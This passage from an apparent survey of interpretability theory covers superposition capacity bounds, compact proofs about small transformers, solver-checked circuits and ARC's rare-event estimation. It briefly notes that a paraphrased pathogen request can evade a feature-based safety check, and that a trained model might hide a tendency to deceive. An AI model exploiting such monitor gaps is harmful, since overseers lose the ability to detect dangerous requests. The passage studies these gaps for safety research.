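*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers, for which a width of $2^{2k-1}(p-1)/2$ is sufficient. For four numbers modulo 47, this is 2,944 neurons. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models how a network with squared activations learns its frequencies one after another during training, but leaves open the question of exactly why Fourier features emerge. Morwani and colleagues also proved that for shuffles and many other groups, margin maximisation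 leads networks to learn features based on the group's representations. This supports Chughtai and colleagues' claim about which features networks learn, but not their claim that networks multiply matrices.

### How much detail counts as the same algorithm

Whether two models share an algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes it. Sun and Toneva found that if a definition of equivalence ignores the level of abstraction altogether, it gives pathological results. For modular addition, the descriptions range from one that fits a single model to one that may even fit a large language model:

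| Description | Networks it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adds angles at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Nanda and colleagues' main model | how the neurons divide the work |
| Adds two points on a circle to get a point in a disc | Clock and Pizza models, and MLPs that add the embeddings | which frequencies, and how far the scores depend on $a-b$ |
| Uses one frequency per first-layer neuron and combines several frequencies | nearly all of McCracken and colleagues' networks | disc or doughnut |
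| Combines partial results that are ambiguous alone | all of the above and Llama-3.1-8B | what the partial results are |

The last row draws on work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, it uses this mechanism rather than a separate circuit for arithmetic modulo 12. The mechanism combines parallel computations that are each ambiguous on their own, just as small networks combine frequencies that are each ambiguous. Llama and the small networks are alike in this respect, but nobody could have inferred the base-10 mechanism from a transformer trained to add modulo 113.

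Any row specific enough for someone to write down weights from it can lead to a construction, but predicting how a particular model will fail takes more detail. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the circles from a Pizza model, it failed on pairs of inputs that were particular distances apart, while the accuracy of a Clock model with only one circle left did not depend on the distance. The description in the third row fits both models, so it cannot predict this difference.

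## How many features and facts a layer can hold

The modular-addition networks had more than enough neurons, with 512 for about five frequencies, but language models seem to track far more properties of their input than they have neurons. Interpretability researchers call these properties, such as whether a text is in French, features. They proposed that networks fit the extra features in by superposition, which means representing them by slightly overlapping directions. Theorists then asked how many features and facts a layer of a given size can hold, whatever its weights.

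### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks do this. Its simplest model compresses the strengths $x$ of five features into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then approximates all five as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. The training loss weights some features more heavily than others. The researchers varied the features' sparsity, or how often each one is absent.

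- When every feature is usually present, the model keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Opposite directions work because of the ReLU. Suppose two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If only the first is present, the reading for the second is $-1$, which the ReLU turns into zero. If both are present with equal strength, they cancel and the model loses both. At 80% sparsity, two independent features are present together only 4% of the time, so the space saved outweighs the occasional error. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, and the model needs a negative bias to remove the false signal.

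### Nearly orthogonal directions

Only a few nearly orthogonal directions fit in two dimensions, but the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. To prove this, choose $N$ vectors by flipping a coin to set each entry to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, so that every vector has length 1.

1. The overlap (dot product) of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each $1/d$ or $-1/d$. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$.
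2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits the probability that the overlap reaches $\varepsilon$ in either direction to $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$.
3. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps this much is at most $N(N-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. This is below 1 whenever $N \le e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}$, so some choice of $N$ vectors has no such pair.

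For $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $e^{10.24}$, or about 28,000 directions. Doubling $d$ squares this number. But the guarantee is weak for smaller overlaps. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives only 12 directions, although 4,096 exactly orthogonal ones exist.

Overlaps add up when several features are present. With five features present and all overlaps below 0.1, the readout is below 0.5 for an absent feature and above 0.6 for a present one, so a threshold can separate them. With 100 present, no threshold works in the worst case, but random overlaps mostly cancel and the typical error is only about 0.16.

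Overlap also makes circuits harder to describe. If a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 5, and feature B overlaps A by 0.1, the neuron also responds to B with a weight of 0.5, even if that connection does nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole circuit.

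### Why computing takes more room than storing

A layer that only stores features needs a direction for each. A layer that computes new features also needs weights that record which inputs to combine. Suppose it has $m$ input features and must compute $m'$ new ones, each the AND of a chosen pair, such as "in French" and "about law". There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs to choose from, and different choices require different weights. The weights must therefore contain at least about

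$$m' \log_2 \frac{m(m-1)}{2} \text{ bits.}$$

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network needs at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits of parameters to compute $m'$ features, even if it may err on some inputs. If the weight matrices are square and each weight has a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features.

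The table compares this ceiling with the geometric guarantee, assuming a single square matrix of 8-bit weights and as many new features as input features.

| Width | Directions guaranteed at overlaps below 0.1 | Most ANDs the matrix can specify |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 3.2 million |
| 8,192 | 784 million | 12 million |
| 16,384 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 43 million |

Adler and Shavit describe an exponential gap between how much a layer can store and how much it can compute. At these tolerances, the gap appears only at widths above 4,096. At 4,096, the upper bound on computing is still higher than the lower bound on storing.

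The lower bound applies to any activation function and any arrangement of the network, because it depends only on the number of bits in the weights. It shows that a network below the bound can't compute some set of ANDs but, like the counting argument for attention heads, gives no specific example. The bound is also hard to test on a real model, since nobody knows how many features such a model computes. According to Adler and Shavit, researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number might be orders of magnitude higher.

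### Building ANDs from random subsets

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a network that makes the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs available at once, assuming that at most $s$ inputs are active. A pair's AND is available if there is a read-off vector whose dot product with the neurons' outputs is within $\varepsilon$ of the right answer on every allowed input.

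A layer could compute the AND of every pair of inputs with one neuron per pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. But 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of $-1$, so that it responds only when at least two inputs in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives that pair's AND.

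Suppose there are 40,000 neurons, and each has a 5% chance of being connected to any given input. About 100 neurons are then connected to both inputs in a given pair. If only those two inputs are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is active together with an unrelated input, only about five of the 100 output 1, and the average is about 0.05.

For a fixed $s$, the proof requires a width of order $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, which grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. But with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a hidden constant of 1, that width is more than one neuron per pair until $m$ reaches almost 400,000. The example shows that random subsets can save neurons at much smaller values of $m$ than the proof guarantees. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem requires a width of order $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors,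 although the paper's abstract gives the larger figure $m^{2/3}$.

This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's ceiling. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to record which ANDs to use. That choice lies in the read-off vectors, which don't count towards the width.

Computing in several steps is harder because the small errors grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the errors, and prove that a network of width about $m^{2/3}s^2$ can then imitate a Boolean circuit of width $m$ on almost all sparse inputs. The network needs two layers for each layer of the circuit. Adler and Shavit's own construction computes any chosen set of $m'$ ANDs without error, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and a constant number of layers. For a million ANDs, if all hidden factors are 1, the three formulas give:

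- about 4,500 neurons for the lower bound,
- 20,000 for Adler and Shavit's construction,
- 10,000 for $m^{2/3}$.

So the construction with the better growth rate is not clearly smaller at this size.

These constructions rely on sparse inputs. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the size of Adler and Shavit's construction by about $v2^v \log m$, and $v2^v$ is 10,240 for ten features. They point out that a single layer with even modest superposition and no limit on active features would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which concerns how fast an algorithm can find two orthogonal vectors in a large set. This is now weaker evidence that a limit is needed, because the conjecture's main support was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which has since been refuted.

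Some evidence suggests that training finds similar solutions. One of Adler and Shavit's techniques sends each input to a group of neurons assigned to a particular output, and these groups partly overlap. Adler and others later found the same arrangement in small networks after ordinary training.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND available. A probe can therefore find a feature that training did not produce and no later layer uses. This is a theoretical reason for the caution about probes in the section on circuit claims.

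### Facts as sums of outer products

"The capital of France is Paris" is an association between an input and an answer. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, asked how many associations a transformer can store. Give each input $x$ a random unit vector $e_x$ and each answer $y$ a random unit vector $u_y$. A single matrix can store all the facts as a sum:

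$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Looking up $x$ means multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ and choosing the answer whose vector best matches the result. The right answer scores about 1. Each other fact adds noise equal to the product of two overlaps, about $1/d$ in size with a random sign. For $N$ facts, the total noise is about $\sqrt{N}/d$, so the method works while $N$ stays somewhat below $d^2$, the number of weights in $W$.

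With $d = 4{,}096$ and 100,000 facts, the noise is about 0.08, far below the right answer's score. With 10 million facts it is about 0.77, and some wrong answer will usually score higher than the right one. Exactly orthogonal vectors would allow only 4,096 facts, so the overlaps increase capacity here.

This version requires a different answer for every input. An MLP of width $m$ avoids that restriction and stores a number of facts proportional to $md$, again up to logarithmic factors. It effectively raises the overlaps between inputs to a power $k$, so with $k = 3$ an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001.

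Nichani and colleagues then placed these memories inside a one-layer transformer. Each prompt hides a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among random filler tokens. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. The transformer can answer every prompt if the MLP has on the order of $SR$ weights and the heads' dimensions add up to about $S + R$, enough for them to pick out the relevant tokens. For 10,000 subjects and 100 relations, that means about a million MLP weights and 10,100 head dimensions, before logarithmic factors. For comparison, one layer of GPT-2 small has 768 head dimensions. The attention matrices can also store facts, so a model can use fewer MLP weights if it has more attention weights, and vice versa.

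No design can do much better, because storing an arbitrary answer for each of $N$ facts, with $M$ possible answers, takes $N \log_2 M$ bits. Some earlier constructions memorise $N$ labels with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, but each parameter needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so the total is still proportional to $N$. Nichani and colleagues' construction for a single matrix needs far fewer bits per weight, which is closer to how real models store numbers.

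### Capacity in trained models

The measurements agree with the predicted growth. Nichani and colleagues trained single matrices and MLPs of various sizes and recorded the most facts each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. This number grew in proportion to the number of weights, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the capacity of transformer language models trained on synthetic facts grew almost linearly with model size. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent reached a capacity of about $md$ in some settings.

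The agreement between predicted and measured capacity is weak evidence that language models store facts by adding up outer products, because any method that wastes only a constant share of its bits has a capacity proportional to its parameter count. The theory of training makes a more specific prediction. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model goes through a stage of learning in which it uses only the relation, so if asked for the capital of France, it would guess among capitals in general.

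### Do single neurons have one job?

Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. Researchers usually dealt with this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. A proof that relies on this approximation has to bound its error. By late 2026, several groups were arguing that much of this effort was unnecessary.

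In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first described it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit there that seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader features, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing in unrelated ones.

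For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. These preliminary figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Some neurons appear to mix jobs because a single job gradually expanded. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

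Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write instead of what activates them. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so the vector it adds to the residual stream varies only in size and sign. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output has one meaning even though its inputs look unrelated. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

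This is good evidence that the random constructions don't describe trained MLPs. In the 40,000-neuron example, each neuron is connected to about 50 inputs and helps compute more than 1,200 unrelated ANDs, so it would not have one main function.

The evidence on sparsity is more mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

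inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rose from 14,000 to 286,000. If each of those neurons stood for a separate feature, more than a fifth of the features would be active at once, which is far too many for the constructions above. A neuron can have a clear job while the computation for one token still involves too many neurons for anyone to follow.

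### What clean neurons would change

A model whose neurons each respond to a single feature could still have superposition elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from the explanation that features outnumber dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. This is plausible given the sizes involved. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that all write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their output vectors could not all be orthogonal even if each neuron represented only one feature.

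A more basic objection is to the idea that features are directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. In the toy models, a stronger vector only means more of the same feature. The experiment shows that a direction need not have one meaning at every strength. It does not show that models normally store features this way, because Hewitt searched for vectors with this property.

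None of these disputes affects the lower bounds of Adler and Shavit or the bit count for facts, because these results assume nothing about neurons or directions. They limit what a layer can hold whether or not a trained model comes close to the limit. The near-orthogonality theorem remains true as geometry, but it matters only where models use directions, most plausibly in the residual stream. The constructions still prove that suitable weights exist, but clean neurons would undermine the step from those constructions to a circuit finding, since a model can store many facts by reusing neurons such as the one for "John" in different combinations.

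Proving something about a trained circuit would be easier if most neurons had a single function. A proof has to account for every interference weight that could change the answer, and there should be fewer of these weights in that case. But Cammarata's audits left 2–4% of neurons unexplained, and a proof that covers every input has to account for them too.

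## Proofs about a single trained model

Constructions concern idealised weights, and lower bounds concern all possible weights. One can instead take the exact weights that training produced, including every small interference term, and prove a statement about that model's behaviour on all inputs in some domain. Such a proof goes further than a circuit finding (A), which relies on a sample of inputs. It establishes expressibility (B) only for the domain it covers, and only if it rules out every error. It doesn't show what other weights can do (C).

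Running a model on every input in a finite domain proves how it performs, but the proof is usually very long. A compact proof is shorter because it uses knowledge of the model's mechanism. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much shorter these proofs can be, and how much weaker their guarantees become, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### The largest of four numbers

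Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, a width of 32, and no MLP or layer normalisation. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which leaves about 13,000 errors per model.

The goal is to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all these inputs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a procedure, given any model weights, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that procedure on one trained model. The theorem is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the second part.

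The exhaustive proof takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 141 trillion. For 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about $2^{148}$, which is roughly $2^{70}$ times the number of operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, so 30 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 29. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

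### How understanding shortens the proof

The first shortcut works because a head computes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 30, 21 and positions are ignored. The model is right if it scores 30 higher than every other answer. Multiplying 30's lead over any one wrong answer by the total attention weight before normalisation gives a sum with one term for each number in the input. The term for 7 doesn't depend on the 12, and vice versa, so this sum is the average of the sums for 7, 7, 30, 21 and 12, 12, 30, 21. If the model is right on those two inputs, both of their sums are positive, so their average is positive and the model must be right on the original input too.

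The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It assumes the least favourable order to allow for positions. This version takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive proof, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

A shorter proof avoids considering three numbers together by finding the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, even when two parts depend on the same number. Suppose one part contributes 10 to the lead if the largest number is 40 and 0 if it is 50, while another part contributes −10 and 0 in the same two cases. The total is always 0, but the separate minima are 0 and −10, so the proof can only guarantee a total of at least −10, as if the largest number could be 40 and 50 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking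 the minima. That change alone raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The next simplification concerns the table of attention scores, which has an entry for every pair of last number and attended number. Almost all of the table follows one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so a proof can compute it exactly and only bound the rest.

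Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and the table gives average results for six of them. The last column shows how many numbers are still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about the model's structure.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
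| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, with score errors bounded without multiplying matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The exhaustive proof leaves 1.1 billion numbers unexplained because it treats each of the 64 output scores on each input as a separate fact.

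The last three strategies save no computation at this size. They reduce the computation needed to check the attention scores for larger vocabularies, but Gross and colleagues found no similar shortcut for the copying step, which still takes most of the computation. The researchers take this as a sign that they understand copying less well. The quality of an explanation also affects the bound. At a fixed proof length, models whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely tended to get better guarantees.

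The approach becomes more useful as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to 604 more models. The second strategy in the table took under two minutes to guarantee accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for models that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, respectively.

### Why small errors ruin the bounds

The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, Gross and colleagues found only what looked like noise. Most of this noise cancels in the product, which makes it harmless, but they had no explanation for the cancellation that was shorter than doing the multiplication.

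Suppose every entry in the four matrices were 1 or −1 at random. Since the width is 32, each entry of the product would be a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms. The sum would typically have a magnitude of about 181, but a bound based only on the magnitude of the matrix entries has to allow for 32,768.

The table shows how this affected one trained model. The second column gives an upper limit on how much the noise can change the difference between two attention scores. Before the usual division by $\sqrt{32}$, the scores rise by about 7 per step on average. The last column uses this average to estimate how far apart two numbers must be for the limit to guarantee that the larger one gets more attention.

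| Method | Bound on the error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 1 |
| Use the most the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 | 2 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 7 |
| Bound differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | none is enough |

The fourth method needs the least computation of those that still give a useful result. When Gross and colleagues used it in place of a method that multiplies some of the matrices together, the guaranteed accuracy for this model fell from 63.5% to 29.3%. This drop arose within a single attention head, and they expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks. They also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up.

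### An MLP that computes areas

The models above have no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the MLP in the Pizza type of modular-addition model. Earlier researchers had run this MLP on every pair of inputs to establish what it computes. Yip and colleagues wanted an explanation that someone could check from the weights alone, in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights.

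They found that each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve. For frequency $k$, here including the factor $2\pi/59$ for addition modulo 59, the relevant identity is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is the score that answer $c$ should get. A real MLP has a limited number of neurons, each with its own shift $\phi_i$, so it replaces the integral with a sum of rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's weights determine the rectangle's width, and its activation and output direction determine the height. The trained weights fit this account closely, since the shift in a neuron's output was almost exactly twice the shift in its input.

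To bound the error, Yip and colleagues treated the linear half of the ReLU exactly. The absolute-value half gives a curve with slope at most 2, so the curve differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the horizontal distance from $\phi_i$. Adding up these differences gives one bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. For the four frequencies in their main model, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is loose partly because it doesn't include the cancellation between errors above and below the curve.

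Assuming that the MLP outputs nothing would give an error of 100%, so a lower error shows that the explanation accounts for some of what the MLP does. It doesn't prove that the model adds correctly. Yip and colleagues also trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output, as the explanation requires. Those 100 models used 358 frequencies between them, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of these frequencies.

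The analysis also revealed that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the main model's scores, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula, even though the model has constant attention. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This weaker response adds to the right answer's score when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, where Pizza is weakest. The two formulas therefore describe different parts of one model's computation.

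### Circuits that a solver can check

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a solver, a program that searches for an input that violates a claim and either returns one or proves that none exists. For a circuit and a stated set of inputs, Somani checks four claims:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a simple reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the input don't affect the answer.
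- Every connection is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the final residual stream don't affect the answer.

A solver can find errors in explanations that pass ordinary tests. In one case, a proposed program for choosing the closing quotation mark matched a circuit on every example in a dataset. The solver then found an input, one double quote between two exclamation marks, for which the program output a double quote and the circuit output a single one.

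All four claims held for two circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 weights. Scaling up to a model the size of GPT-2 small was much harder. Somani first searched for circuits that choose the right closing bracket and tested each one on new prompts. The first circuit was right on 247 of 256 prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512 of its prompts, but only because it included all 144 attention heads. A 17-connection circuit for quotation marks missed one prompt out of 512. Such scores would normally be excellent evidence for a circuit, but a single exception rules out a proof.

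Somani therefore changed the model to make it easier to verify. The new version has no layer normalisation, and its attention and MLPs use piecewise-linear functions. Short programs determine where two selected heads attend. Somani then retrained only these two heads' value and output matrices, so that training couldn't create a route around the programs. One of the two heads proved unnecessary. The final circuit for quotation marks has three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining head, and from that head to the output.

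All four claims held for this circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and checking them took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on each prompt would have been enough for the first claim, but not for the fourth, which covers infinitely many small changes. If each entry of the final residual vector may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the lead $m$ of the right quotation mark over the wrong one falls by at most $\varepsilon\,\lVert u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}\rVert_1$, where $u$ is a token's unembedding vector and the norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The answer is therefore safe whenever

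$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\lVert u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}\rVert_1}.$$

The smallest value of this ratio over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015. It limits changes to a vector inside the model and is not a guarantee about changes to the text.

This result is precise, but it applies to a model that Somani partly built by hand. It doesn't show that the unmodified model closes quotation marks in three steps. Before Somani installed the programs, ablating both selected heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the model already had a backup mechanism. The solver also found an input outside the list that makes the verified circuit fail.

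### Certifying sparse replacement networks

Many descriptions of language models come from sparse autoencoders or other replacement networks, which replace part of the model. Any error in a replacement network carries over to the description. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) developed circuit discovery with provable guarantees for vision models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) later applied formal verification to the replacement networks of language models.

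They first showed that a slight paraphrase can change the descriptions. In their opening example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen concern pathogens, but those for the paraphrased request concern workplace culture. A safety check based on features might therefore let the paraphrased request through.

Ladner and Althoff tested nine replacement networks for five open models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Averaged over a model's layers, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, or about 11 to 18 of the 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range was 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features. These figures cover only the paraphrases they tried, and other paraphrases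 could produce less overlap.

A network that always showed the same features would be perfectly stable but useless, so Ladner and Althoff also bounded the replacement's error. They collected a layer's activations for many variants of a sentence and considered every point in the region between them. A verifier then proved an upper limit on the largest error in any coordinate, while a search for points with large errors gave a lower limit. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the increase isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier.

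Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 on whole regions of activations instead of single points, which cut the certified error limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

This may be largely due to GPT-2 rather than its replacement network. Ladner and Althoff point out that GPT-2 itself changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful description of a fragile model should change as well.

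Each guarantee also applies to only one layer, and an untested paraphrase could produce activations outside the certified region. To cover the whole model, the region at each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer can produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating typical behaviour, instead of proving worst-case bounds, may avoid the problem of compounding errors. Making such estimates is the main project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work. A heuristic argument in ARC's sense derives an estimate from a network's structure and treats quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. In the example with random signs, it would estimate an error of about 181 instead of the worst-case 32,768.

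The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to appear in any test. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only a few million.

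If the three events in this example always happened together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC conjectures that such a correlation must have a structural cause, and that a good explanation of the network would include that cause. The estimate therefore depends on how complete the explanation is.

ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, about as long as its weights, with which a structural estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined, but the idea is that it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If 100 random inputs all give the output 1, sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for the average output, while a mechanistic estimate would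 stay near its starting value until someone supplied a reason for the pattern. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle could also serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

ARC's most recent published result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), concerns untrained networks. It estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over random inputs by tracking statistics of the activations from layer to layer, starting with the means and covariances. The effect of a weight matrix on these statistics is easy to compute. The effect of the activation function is harder to compute, but if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, for example, the average output of a ReLU is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Further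 statistics, called higher cumulants, correct for departures from a bell curve.

For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their method takes only time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the activation functions are polynomials and $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/n$. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events.

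Trained networks are harder to explain than random ones because training creates structure that random weights lack. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. There is also a theoretical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If weights could hide a mechanism in this way, no efficient method could find it by studying the finished network, and compact proofs would face the same difficulty. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms.

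A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an explanation of limited length has to leave things out. It would need to include a hidden tendency to deceive while omitting other details equally irrelevant to the model's performance, and it isn't clear what would ensure this. Someone who had returned to ARC later replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026, but this is difficult to assess without a worked example. Even if the plan succeeds, the explanations may be as long as the network and unreadable to people, so they need not contain anything like a circuit.

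### From one model to a family

Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs combines a theorem that covers every model with their architecture and a computation that is specific to one model. One could prove something about a family of models by replacing the computation with conditions that many sets of weights satisfy.

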